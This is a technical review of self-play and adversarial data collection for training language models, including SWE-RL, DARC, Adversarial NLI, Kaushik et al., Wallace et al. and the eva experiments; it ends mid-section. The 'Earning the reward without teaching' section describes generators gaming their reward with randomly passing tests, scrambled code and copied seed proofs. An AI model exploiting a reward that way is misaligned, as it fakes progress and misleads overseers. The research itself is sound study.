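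Shirali and colleagues propose a hierarchical design that does better when labels are clean. It treats three rounds and their vote as one unit, collects the errors of that vote, and uses them to start a second unit and then a third. A final vote combines the three units' predictions. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of annotation, done one after another. Another layer would take 27 rounds, and the longest experiment with human writers that Shirali and colleagues knew of had run for 20.

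The proven bound is 543ε³, which is lower than 11ε² only if ε is below about 2%. At ε = 1%, tripling the annotation roughly halves the guaranteed error, from 0.11% to 0.054%.

### Earning the reward without teaching

The annotators in this model report errors faithfully, but a trained generator learns to do whatever earns reward. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why that can stop progress. Its system trains one language model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them, and uses tests to check the repairs. The language model tries to repair each bug eight times. If s is the measured solve rate, the generator's reward is 1 − 1.8s when s is strictly between 0 and 1, −0.8 when s is exactly 0 or 1, and −1 when the bug is invalid.

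Under this formula, the generator's best strategy is to hold the solve rate at roughly 20% to 25%, whether or not the policy is learning. Bugs that are almost impossible to fix earn it less, even though the formula seems to favour them, because eight attempts are too few to distinguish them from impossible ones. If the true solve rate is 5%, two-thirds of groups contain no success, and the generator earns −0.28 on average. At a true solve rate of 25% it earns 0.37, which is close to the maximum.

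A generator that controls the difficulty of its own problems doesn't have to improve to keep being rewarded, unlike a chess player, who has to improve to keep beating an improving opponent. Wei and colleagues describe two ways the generator could get its best reward indefinitely.

The first is to write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. If the developers ban randomness, the test can compute a pseudo-random result from the text of the submitted code, and the generator can scramble the codebase so that the policy never finds the trick. The policy then has nothing to learn. A generator rewarded for true regret would gain nothing from this, since no policy could do better.

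The second way is to stay within one narrow kind of problem and adjust its length. Suppose the policy solves medium-difficulty problems of this kind 80% of the time. If it must get all six problems in a chain right, its solve rate is 26%. When the policy reaches 90% on single problems, the generator moves to chains of 13, and at 95% to chains of 27, so the solve rate stays near 25%. The policy becomes more reliable at one thing and trains on nothing else. Regret doesn't rule this out, because a perfect policy would solve every chain.

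Wei and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't fully optimise the generator. They recommend starting it from large and varied real data, such as code repositories or documents, and keeping it close to the behaviour its instructions describe. The generator can still learn to write valid problems and roughly judge their difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve natural language without continued human text, since two models can communicate well in a language people wouldn't understand.

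This argument is about what a capable generator could do. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that even a very intelligent generator might not find these strategies if it doesn't know what situation it is in. However, there is some evidence of the general problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that generators rewarded only on solve rate drift towards artificially complex problems over long runs.

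The argument also assumes that the generator's reward depends only on the solve rate, and *CompassPlay* (2026) drops that assumption. Its reward is higher the more closely the direction in which training on a new problem would move the policy's parameters matches the direction that would improve the policy on a reference set. Problems with equal solve rates can therefore earn different rewards. In an experiment with generated code tasks and a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, this reward beat a solve-rate reward by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics.

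But it also created a new exploit in a theorem-proving version, where the reference was the proof of a seed theorem that the generator could see. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible problems were near-copies of their seeds. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

### A generator that aims at last round's policy

Rounds can also go badly when the generator isn't exploiting anything. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the solve rate depends on the policy's ability minus the problem's difficulty, and the generator aims for a solve rate of 50%. Suppose ability is 0 and difficulty is 0.5, which gives a solve rate of 38%, so the generator learns to write easier problems. Meanwhile, training raises the policy's ability to 1. It would now solve the old problems 62% of the time, so the generator should have made them harder.

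Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the policy improves by more than the gap the generator is trying to close. They saw similar swings when they reproduced R-Zero, a self-play system for reasoning problems. The fourth generator's problems were easier than the third's for every version of the policy, and the fifth's were harder again. Since the generator can correct itself in the next round, the reversal explains unstable difficulty better than it explains a permanent stop in improvement.

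To fix this, they train the generator against a fixed model and have it write problems at whatever difficulty the developers request. This keeps the generator's target from changing during training, but the generator no longer measures the current policy's weaknesses.

### What a closed loop can teach

In the coat problem, a wrong answer was marked correct because it was the policy's most common answer. If the policy writes a hundred more discount problems and marks them the same way, all hundred answer keys may contain the same mistake. In that case, training on the extra problems can't correct it.

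*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of this limit. Let P be the policy's parameters at the start of a round, Q the training data it generates, P′ its parameters after training, and X the ability it is meant to acquire. If nothing enters from outside, then

I(P′; X) ≤ I(P, Q; X) = I(P; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The trained policy can't contain more information about X than the policy it started from. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists what breaks the assumption: new human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier that is independent of the current model. R-Zero comes close to a closed loop, since it labels problems by majority vote. Systems that run code bring in information from outside, though only of a certain kind.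 Wei and colleagues point out that a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn all the details of Python but not what real codebases contain.

AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from only the rules and its own games, which the inequality, taken literally, seems to rule out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already determine every good move. A real model has to work those moves out, and training can store the results.

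A generator can therefore have an advantage over a policy with identical weights. For example, it can multiply 53 by 61 and write a prompt that requires factoring 3,233. The generator already has the answer because it started with the factors, while the policy has to find them. Once the policy has learned to factor four-digit numbers, it learns nothing from more prompts like this one.

A problem can be hard to solve without giving a model much to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what happens when a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells. The models learned one rule almost at once, made no progress on a second, whose output was too chaotic to predict, and kept improving on a third. The programs for the three rules were nearly identical and used the same amount of computation, but only the third produced much structure that the models could learn.

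Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply this idea to self-play and argue that each round must supply new structure that the policy can learn with its available capacity and reasoning time. The generator can supply it by posing problems that are easier to write than to solve, or by using outside sources. The policy may also need more parameters or longer reasoning as the problems become richer. In their self-play runs on code, the estimated amount of learnable structure fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The experiments were small, the measure is new, and they caution that learnable structure may not be useful for the task.

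*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into two conditions for open-ended tasks. Its generator and judge read a document that the policy doesn't see, and the judge writes grading criteria from it. The policy has to search for the information it needs. The first condition is that the task must depend on the document (I(task; document) > 0). "Write about bridges" carries very little information about the document because it could come from almost any document. The second condition is that the criteria must depend on the document in ways the task doesn't already reveal (I(criteria; document | task) > 0). If the only criteria are to stay on topic and write three paragraphs, the document adds nothing to the grading.

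As the policy gets better at finding the missing details, this gap closes, and the generator has to write tasks where the gap is still open. Useless material can also easily meet the two conditions. For example, a criterion that gives a mark for repeating a photo caption depends on the document and isn't revealed by the task, but learning to satisfy it wouldn't make the policy better at answering questions about bridges.

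## Experiments with people who write examples to fool a model

Before language models could write useful prompts for other models, researchers paid people to do it. In adversarial data collection, a person writes an example, sees the model's answer at once, and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake. Researchers then use the examples to test or train models. In 2021, several groups compared this method with an untargeted control, in which people wrote examples without trying to fool a model.

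Most of these experiments used one of two tasks. In question answering, the model receives a passage and a question, and must select the words in the passage that answer the question. Researchers score the answers by exact match, the percentage identical to the reference answer, or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. In natural language inference, the model receives a passage and a short statement, the hypothesis, and must decide whether the passage makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Given "The shop shut at six and nobody stayed behind", the hypothesis "The shop was empty at seven" would probably count as an entailment, although a careful reader might object that someone could have entered after six.

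### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected examples of natural language inference in three rounds. Workers received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model assigned to each label. They had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the examples that had fooled the model. The researchers then trained a new model on these examples and older data, and workers tried to fool that model in the next round.

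The model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of all examples, but the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 9.5% of them, so about half of the apparent failures were unconfirmed. An automatic generator that writes its own answer key and earns a reward whenever the policy disagrees with that key could get much of its reward from unconfirmed failures like these.

Nie and colleagues also replaced part of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples and trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers adapt to specific tasks, on the result. Its accuracy on first-round adversarial examples rose from 45% to 73%, and its accuracy on later rounds rose by 15 to 17 points. Its scores on two ordinary datasets moved by half a point or less in either direction. Nie and colleagues concluded that a model learns more from each adversarial example than from each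 ordinary one, but the evidence is clear only for adversarial test examples. The ordinary scores also held up because much of the training data was still ordinary. When RoBERTa trained on adversarial examples alone, it scored 83.5% on SNLI, one of the ordinary datasets, compared with 92.6% after ordinary training, though it also had far fewer examples to learn from.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a public website of the same name that extended the method from the two tasks above to sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In each of the four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples people wrote caused confirmed model errors. An adversarial inference example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two older datasets. Kiela and colleagues built the site mainly to test models and acknowledged that it was less clear whether the data was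 useful for training in general.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They took 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. Another tried to fool ELECTRA, a newer model, and a control group wrote questions with no model. Everyone earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage. Workers facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The model's answer counted as wrong if its F1 overlap with the writer's answer was below 40%. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

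The researchers then built three matched datasets. The "fooling" dataset contained the adversarial questions that had fooled BERT. If two of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled it, two questions drawn at random from the same five went into the "random adversarial" dataset, and two drawn at random from the control group's five went into the "ordinary" dataset. Each dataset therefore had the same passages and the same number of questions per passage, for a total of about 11,300 questions per dataset. Kaushik and colleagues built three more datasets in the same way for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every dataset.

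They tested the trained models on two kinds of outside data. The adversarial test sets came from Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, who had asked people to fool three successively stronger models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The other 12 datasets came from a public competition and covered material such as news, textbooks and biomedical articles. This table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on the three BERT datasets, with six of the 12 as examples:

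| Test set | Fooling | Random adversarial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
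| Average of all 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Kaushik and colleagues report that training on fooling questions gave scores 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher on the adversarial test sets than training on ordinary questions, though the scores in their table imply 10.2 for the middle figure. On the 12 outside datasets, training on fooling questions gave lower scores on all but DROP, whose questions were also written to beat a model. The disadvantage was larger for BERT. Ordinary data was significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets, and on the biomedical questions BERT scored 35.1 after training on ordinary data and 23.5 after training on fooling questions.

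BERT and ELECTRA also improved less reliably on adversarial tests than RoBERTa did. When BERT was trained on questions that had fooled it, it gained two points on one adversarial test set and lost five on another. Questions written to fool ELECTRA were no better than ordinary ones for training it, even when it was tested on adversarial questions.

### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

The same workers wrote the questions for the fooling and random adversarial datasets, on the same passages and for the same bonus. The only difference is that the researchers limited the fooling dataset to questions BERT had got wrong. The ordinary dataset differs from the random adversarial one in that its writers were not trying to fool a model.

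By this comparison, all of RoBERTa's gain on adversarial tests comes from having writers try to fool the model. RoBERTa averaged 33.5 across the three test sets when trained on random adversarial questions, 32.8 when trained on questions that fooled the model, and 24.3 when trained on ordinary questions. On the 12 outside datasets, its average was 1.3 points lower with random adversarial questions than with ordinary ones, and another 4.6 points lower with only the questions that fooled the model. The random adversarial dataset includes some questions that fooled BERT, so the comparison can't show the effect of training only on questions that failed to fool it. But it is strong evidence against keeping only the questions a model got wrong.

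Mistakes in the answer key are one of several likely reasons why the questions that fooled BERT made worse training data. If a writer marks the wrong answer and BERT finds the right one, the question counts as having fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, so some such mistakes probably remained, and they would be most common in the fooling dataset.

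The fooling questions were also less varied. Among the 1,130 questions held out from each dataset, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 random adversarial questions and 50 fooling ones. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers learned to avoid asking for them, and the filter removed most of the questions that still did. A new model trained on the fooling questions gets about a third as many examples involving dates, although dates are just as common in real questions.

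Some failures are due to chance. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The retrained copy gave exactly the right answer to about 20% of the questions on which the original had scored zero. A single wrong answer is therefore a noisy measure of what is hard for a model.

Models trained on questions that fooled BERT do better when they also get ordinary data, but still worse than models trained on ordinary data alone. The models in Kaushik and colleagues' main comparison were not trained on the 23,100 ordinary questions that BERT had learned from before people tried to fool it, so those trained on the fooling questions got BERT's hard cases without its easy ones. When the researchers added those 23,100 questions to each dataset, RoBERTa's average on the 12 outside datasets was 47.7 with ordinary questions,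 47.0 with random adversarial ones and 42.2 with ones that had fooled BERT. Training on the 23,100 questions alone gave 46.6, so adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's average.

Mixing adversarial and ordinary questions worked better in *Beat the AI*. RoBERTa's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions was 82.8 after training on 10,000 of them, and 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. When the researchers combined each adversarial dataset with the full SQuAD training set, the drop in F1 disappeared. But the SQuAD set had about 88,000 questions and each adversarial dataset had 10,000, so most of the training questions were of the same kind as the test questions.

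### An experiment with writing assistants

In another randomised comparison, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) found in *Models in the Loop* that training on adversarial questions gave better results on outside data than training on ordinary ones. They collected 2,000 questions per condition, had three people check each one, and trained ELECTRA on each dataset. The average F1 on the same 12 outside datasets was 58.8 with adversarial questions and 52.0 with ordinary ones. The adversarial dataset gave the higher score on all 12, by between 0.1 points (SQuAD) and 20 points (SearchQA).

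The model in this experiment was so strong that people fooled it with fewer than 2% of their questions. The adversarial dataset therefore consisted almost entirely of failed attempts. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding, although in their experiment trying slightly lowered the average score on outside data. The small size of the datasets may explain part of the difference, since variety matters more when there are few examples. The advantage fell from 6.8 points to 4.0 when the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each dataset. They report a single score per condition, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

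The experiment mainly tested generative annotation assistants, which are language models that suggest questions for the writer to accept, edit or reject. Some assistants were trained on ordinary questions and others on adversarial ones, and some offered the questions that the question-answering model was most likely to get wrong. The median time per adversarial question fell from 61.5 seconds to 38.5 with the fastest version. The rate of fooling the model rose from 1.9% to 9.5% with the most effective version.

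All 15 versions of assisted adversarial writing that researchers tried led to lower averages on the 12 outside datasets (54.5 to 58.4) than unassisted adversarial writing did (58.8). The best versions did improve scores on the two hardest adversarial test sets, by 6.1 and 3.8 points. Writers who weren't asked to fool the model, but were given suggestions chosen for difficulty, fooled it 4.0% of the time, twice the rate of unassisted adversarial writers, yet training on their questions gave an average of only 54.3. A generator's success rate at finding failures is therefore a poor guide to how useful its prompts will be for training.

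### Twenty rounds

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round in which writers faced a fixed model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if the process continued for much longer. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from out-of-copyright books and reduced natural language inference to two labels, entailed or not.

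The researchers ran three versions of the experiment side by side for 20 rounds, collecting 550 hypotheses per round in each. Writers in the first version worked without a model. Those in the second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model trained on three ordinary inference datasets. In the third, the researchers retrained the model after every round on everything writers had produced for it so far. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it if the first three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did.

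The test set was independent of all three versions. Eight specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten paragraphs without a model to consult, aiming for a range of difficulties. The researchers removed 21 examples that ordinary workers often labeled incorrectly. People answered the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best accuracy. Then its benefit levelled off, while models trained on the adversarial data kept improving. Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stall after three rounds, but these models improved well beyond that point. After 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave an accuracy of 84.4%. This was 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies that ordinary data gave an accuracy of about 79%. Wallace and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the examples that only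 one of them gets right. The updated-model data was significantly better than the fixed-model data (p < 0.05) and ordinary data (p < 0.01), and the fixed-model data was significantly better than ordinary data (p < 0.05).

The adversarial data worked better, even with fewer examples. The checks removed 30% of the ordinary hypotheses, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one. However, each adversarial example cost about twice as much. For a project that can afford only a few rounds, ordinary data was cheaper and worked better. After 20 rounds, more ordinary data would probably have added little, because its benefit had levelled off.

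Wallace and colleagues measured how varied the hypotheses were, using samples of equal size:

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the nearest other example (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

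The last row measures accidental clues. For example, if people tend to use "not" when they write false statements, a model can guess the label without reading the passage. Ordinary hypotheses contained more of these clues. The sentences written against the updated model also became more complex over the rounds, while those in the other two versions stayed about the same. The differences in variety are modest, though, and may not have caused the gain in accuracy.

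The comparison between the fixed and updated models comes closest to measuring the value of targeting current weaknesses, because both groups of writers had a model to beat. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different language model, on each final dataset. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data. Writing against a fixed model therefore added 1.5 points, and updating the model added another 1.2. The total gain of 2.7 points is about half the gain for RoBERTa, the model the writers had faced, so part of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa.

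Even the 1.5 points may not come entirely from the model's mistakes. Writers who faced a model could earn a bonus and saw a response to everything they wrote, while the control group had no bonus and saw no responses. Kiela and colleagues suggest that adversarial data may be useful partly because working with a model gives people more incentive to write good examples. None of the three comparisons included a cleaner control, in which writers could earn a bonus for variety with no model involved.

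### Why the results differ

Two findings about training on adversarial data conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues found that it hurt performance on most outside datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found that it helped in the long run.

Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results from datasets containing only questions that had fooled the model. Wallace and colleagues trained on every hypothesis that passed the checks, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their results should be compared with those from Kaushik and colleagues' random sample of adversarial questions. Models trained on that sample scored only 1.3 points below models trained on ordinary questions, or 0.7 points below when both sets were mixed with the original data. Wallace and colleagues also continued training a model that had already been trained on ordinary examples, so the hard examples filled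 gaps in what it had learned.

The number of rounds matters too. After one round, ordinary data did better in both experiments. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of difficult and varied examples is hard to learn from, and that variety helps only when there are enough examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Bartolo and colleagues found that adversarial writing had an advantage with just 2,000 questions.

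Wallace and colleagues' use of just ten paragraphs probably made adversarial writing look better. They collected about 700 hypotheses per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage. Someone asked for the 600th statement about a paragraph is likely to repeat what others have written, unless having to fool a model gives them a reason to look for something new. With three questions per passage, plenty of obvious ones remain. Adversarial writing may therefore help most once ordinary writers have run out of ideas. A general assistant has millions of possible topics, so people writing prompts for it could be far from that point.

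Finally, the tests differed in how closely they matched the training data. Wallace and colleagues' specialists wrote test examples about the same ten paragraphs used in training, while Kaushik and colleagues' 12 datasets had other passages and other styles of question. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing made Wallace and colleagues' model better at those ten paragraphs. But on two inference datasets with different passages, all three versions of their final model did about as well as the model they had started from.

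### The objection that failures are the wrong target

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Their main concern is that such a test can omit every skill the current model has mastered, even skills the task requires, and so concentrate on a few unusual cases. The method also rewards developers for building models that are different rather than better, because a test made from an old model's mistakes may not include the mistakes a new model makes.

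Kaushik and colleagues' missing "when" questions are a small example of the loss of coverage. In *Adversarial NLI*, numerical reasoning featured in 38% of the first-round examples that a specialist analysed, but in less than 19% by the third round. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) argues that writers converge on the kinds of reasoning that the current model handles worst, and that a model trained on their examples should then improve at those, which would explain the drop. If so, each round is narrow but the rounds together cover more. The third round also used new kinds of text, which may account for some of the change.

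The best reply to Bowman and Dahl is Wallace and colleagues' finding that 20 rounds of writing against an updated model produced more varied examples than ordinary writing did. That reply holds only if developers keep the examples from every round. Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping them, because otherwise a model may forget what it learned earlier while writers pursue its latest weakness. They also recommend adding ordinary data and having writers try to fool several different models at once.

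Bowman and Dahl's second concern is disagreement between people. They ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably answer no, but some officials have argued for yes, and neither side is being careless. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that selecting for difficulty is enough to concentrate such cases. They wrote no new examples, but took existing test sets and removed the examples that were easy for a given model, repeating this with 18 models. With the strongest model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on an inference dataset where most had scored between 80% and 90%. Human labellers agreed less on the remaining examples than on the dataset as a whole.

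### From right answers to preferences

In all these experiments, the writer supplied a correct answer that other people could check. A preference-trained assistant often handles requests with no single right answer, and Nie and colleagues wrote that it was less clear how their method would apply to models that generate text. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the writer whether the response is good enough. But a writer who earned a bonus for every bad response could ask for a funny poem about an uncle and then say it isn't funny. If a second person disagreed, there would be no reference answer to settle the matter.

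Requiring several people to agree would remove many of these cases, but it would also remove requests on which people's tastes differ. For tests, Bowman and Dahl suggest recording how often people choose each label. Preference data could work the same way. If six out of ten people prefer response A, the label would be 0.6 instead of a win for A. This would keep disputed prompts from looking like clear failures, but each comparison would need ten labels instead of one.

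When a writer marks the right answer in a passage, a model can learn even from a question it would get wrong a thousand times, but a policy that learns by comparing its own responses needs frontier prompts. Someone writing prompts for such a policy therefore has to sample several responses before deciding that a prompt is useful. This sampling would also reduce accidental failures, such as the 20% that disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT.

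Other lessons probably carry over, although the models in these experiments were small and only had to choose a label or a few words. Developers should keep all the prompts that writers produced while trying to expose a weakness, including those the policy handled well, and mix them with ordinary ones. They should have someone check apparent failures before training on them, and test the trained model on prompts written without any model involved, because models trained on adversarial data did better on adversarial tests even when that data made them worse on other tests.

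Having workers edit existing text may also help. In Dynabench's sentiment task, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited sentences from product and service reviews until the model failed. The edited sentences were more varied. Kaushik and colleagues likewise recommend asking workers to edit existing questions, to limit how much the incentive to fool a model can distort what they write.

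## Rewriting prompts by reward signal: the eva experiments

A language model can also edit existing prompts, as some of the human writers did. Ye and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago developed eva (evolving alignment via asymmetric self-play), which uses a reward model's scores to choose which prompts the language model edits. eva does not train the rewriting model, which follows the same written instructions in every round. Only the prompts it is given to edit change as the policy improves.

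That makes it easy to turn off the targeting without changing anything else. When Ye and colleagues did this, untargeted rewriting still gave about 70% of eva's gain on their main benchmark.

### One round of eva

A round starts with the policy answering each prompt in the current set several times. A reward model scores every answer, and eva gives the prompt a weight equal to its highest score minus its lowest. Ye and colleagues use this gap as their estimate of regret. (Their formula for regret has the opposite sign from the usual one, because it subtracts the best reward from the current one.)

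Here is a small round with invented rewards:

| Prompt | Rewards of four answers | Gap | Expected draws out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 0.90, 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Write a polite email turning down a job offer | 0.55, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for under £40 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Translate the sentence below into Welsh (no sentence follows) | 0.10, 0.12, 0.16, 0.26 | 0.16 | 16 |

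eva draws seed prompts at random in proportion to these gaps, so over half the draws go to the dinner plan. An untargeted generator would draw each prompt about 25 times. The Welsh prompt gets 16 draws although it can't be answered as written, because the reward model happens to like some of the bad answers more than others. eva's published algorithm has no filter that would remove it.

The generator then rewrites each seed several times. Ye and colleagues use Evol-Instruct, a set of rewriting instructions that Xu and colleagues created in 2023 for their WizardLM models. Four of its instructions are "in-depth" and make the prompt more demanding. The "in-breadth" instruction, also called mutation, asks for a different prompt inspired by the old one. Applied to the dinner plan, they might produce these:

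| Instruction | Possible new prompt |
|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for under £40, none taking more than 25 minutes. |
| Deepen | Plan the dinners and explain how each one contributes to a day's protein and iron. |
| Make concrete | Plan seven dinners for two adults from what a discount supermarket sells in February. |
| Require more reasoning | Plan the dinners around two shopping trips, so that nothing fresh is kept for more than three days, and work out what is left of the £40 after each trip. |
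| Mutate | Plan the food for a four-day hike without a stove. |

The policy then answers each new prompt several times, and the reward model scores the answers. Suppose the four answers to the version with the 25-minute limit score 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.75. DPO uses the 0.75 answer as the preferred one and the 0.20 answer as the rejected one, and doesn't use the other two. After the policy has been trained on all the pairs, eva measures the gaps again.

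eva measures the gap on the seed prompt, not on the rewritten one. ACCEL, the maze method that edits high-scoring levels, tests each edited level before storing it. eva trains on rewritten prompts without first checking that their gaps are still wide. A 25-minute limit probably leaves the dinner plan near the frontier, but a budget of £4 probably wouldn't.

With DPO, the policy writes all its answers for a round before training on any of them. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, adds online training, in which the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes. The online algorithm, RLOO, uses every answer. It gives each one a value equal to its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so the four answers above get −0.30,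 −0.10, −0.03 and +0.43.

For online training, eva mixes the newly written prompts with a uniform random sample from a buffer of existing ones. This keeps some ordinary prompts in training even when their gaps are small.

### Setup and main results

The policy was Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 mostly human-written prompts. In the first round, Ye and colleagues trained the policy on 10,000 of these, using ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, to score the answers. eva then rewrote prompts from the same 10,000 for a second round. For comparison, an alternative second round used 10,000 other prompts from UltraFeedback. Ye and colleagues used both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the rewriting, so some of the rewritten prompts may have come from a much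 stronger model than the policy.

Their main test was Arena-Hard, 500 difficult prompts taken from real queries to a public chatbot site. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the policy wins. Before any of this training, Gemma scored 41.3. Ye and colleagues tried DPO and three alternatives to it:

| Training algorithm | After round one | Round two with eva | Round two with new human prompts |
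|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

eva came out ahead of new human prompts every time, by between 0.3 and 6.1 points. In online training with RLOO, it raised the score from 52.6 to 62.4.

These gains didn't extend to six scores from other downstream tests, which changed by less than 0.7 points in either direction when Ye and colleagues added eva to DPO and SPPO training.

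### How much comes from targeting

The 8.5-point gain with DPO combines the effects of a second round of training, rewriting prompts, and choosing which prompts to rewrite. Ye and colleagues ran enough versions to partly separate these effects. The table also gives their results on two other benchmarks. AlpacaEval has 805 general questions and reports a raw win rate and one statistically corrected for judges' preference for long answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a judge grades the answers out of 10.

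| Second round trains on | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 8.66 |
| Old prompts, drawn by gap | 55.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 8.69 |
| Rewritten prompts, untargeted | 57.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 8.71 |
| Rewritten prompts, targeted (eva) | 60.1 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 8.90 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 8.64 |

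On Arena-Hard, untargeted rewriting gains 5.9 points over the first-round model, and targeting adds another 2.6. If targeting comes first, by selecting existing prompts by reward gap, rewriting then adds 4.8 points. Rewriting accounts for more of the total gain in either order.

The table doesn't include a second round on old prompts drawn at random, so we can't tell how much of the 3.7-point gain from reweighting old prompts comes simply from more training. Ye and colleagues do report that training longer on a fixed set of prompts couldn't match eva.

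Targeting matters more when rewriting is compared with new human prompts. A model trained on untargeted rewrites scores 2.3 points lower on Arena-Hard than one trained on new human prompts, and targeting makes up the difference. But the paper compares targeted rewrites with unselected human prompts, so it doesn't show that writing new prompts beats choosing from a large pool of real ones. About 50,000 UltraFeedback prompts remained unused after the first round. A developer could have measured the policy's reward gap on those and trained on the ones with the widest gaps, which would have kept the benefits of targeting without the risks of artificial prompts.

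The rewriting instructions make about as much difference as the targeting. Ye and colleagues still drew seeds by gap but replaced Evol-Instruct with three other methods. Instructions that asked only for greater complexity scored 60.6, and those that asked for higher quality scored 58.7. Self-Instruct, which writes variations on a seed and which they adjusted to keep the new prompts about as long as the old, scored 57.2. Targeted Self-Instruct did slightly worse than untargeted Evol-Instruct.

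### Whether 2.6 points is more than noise

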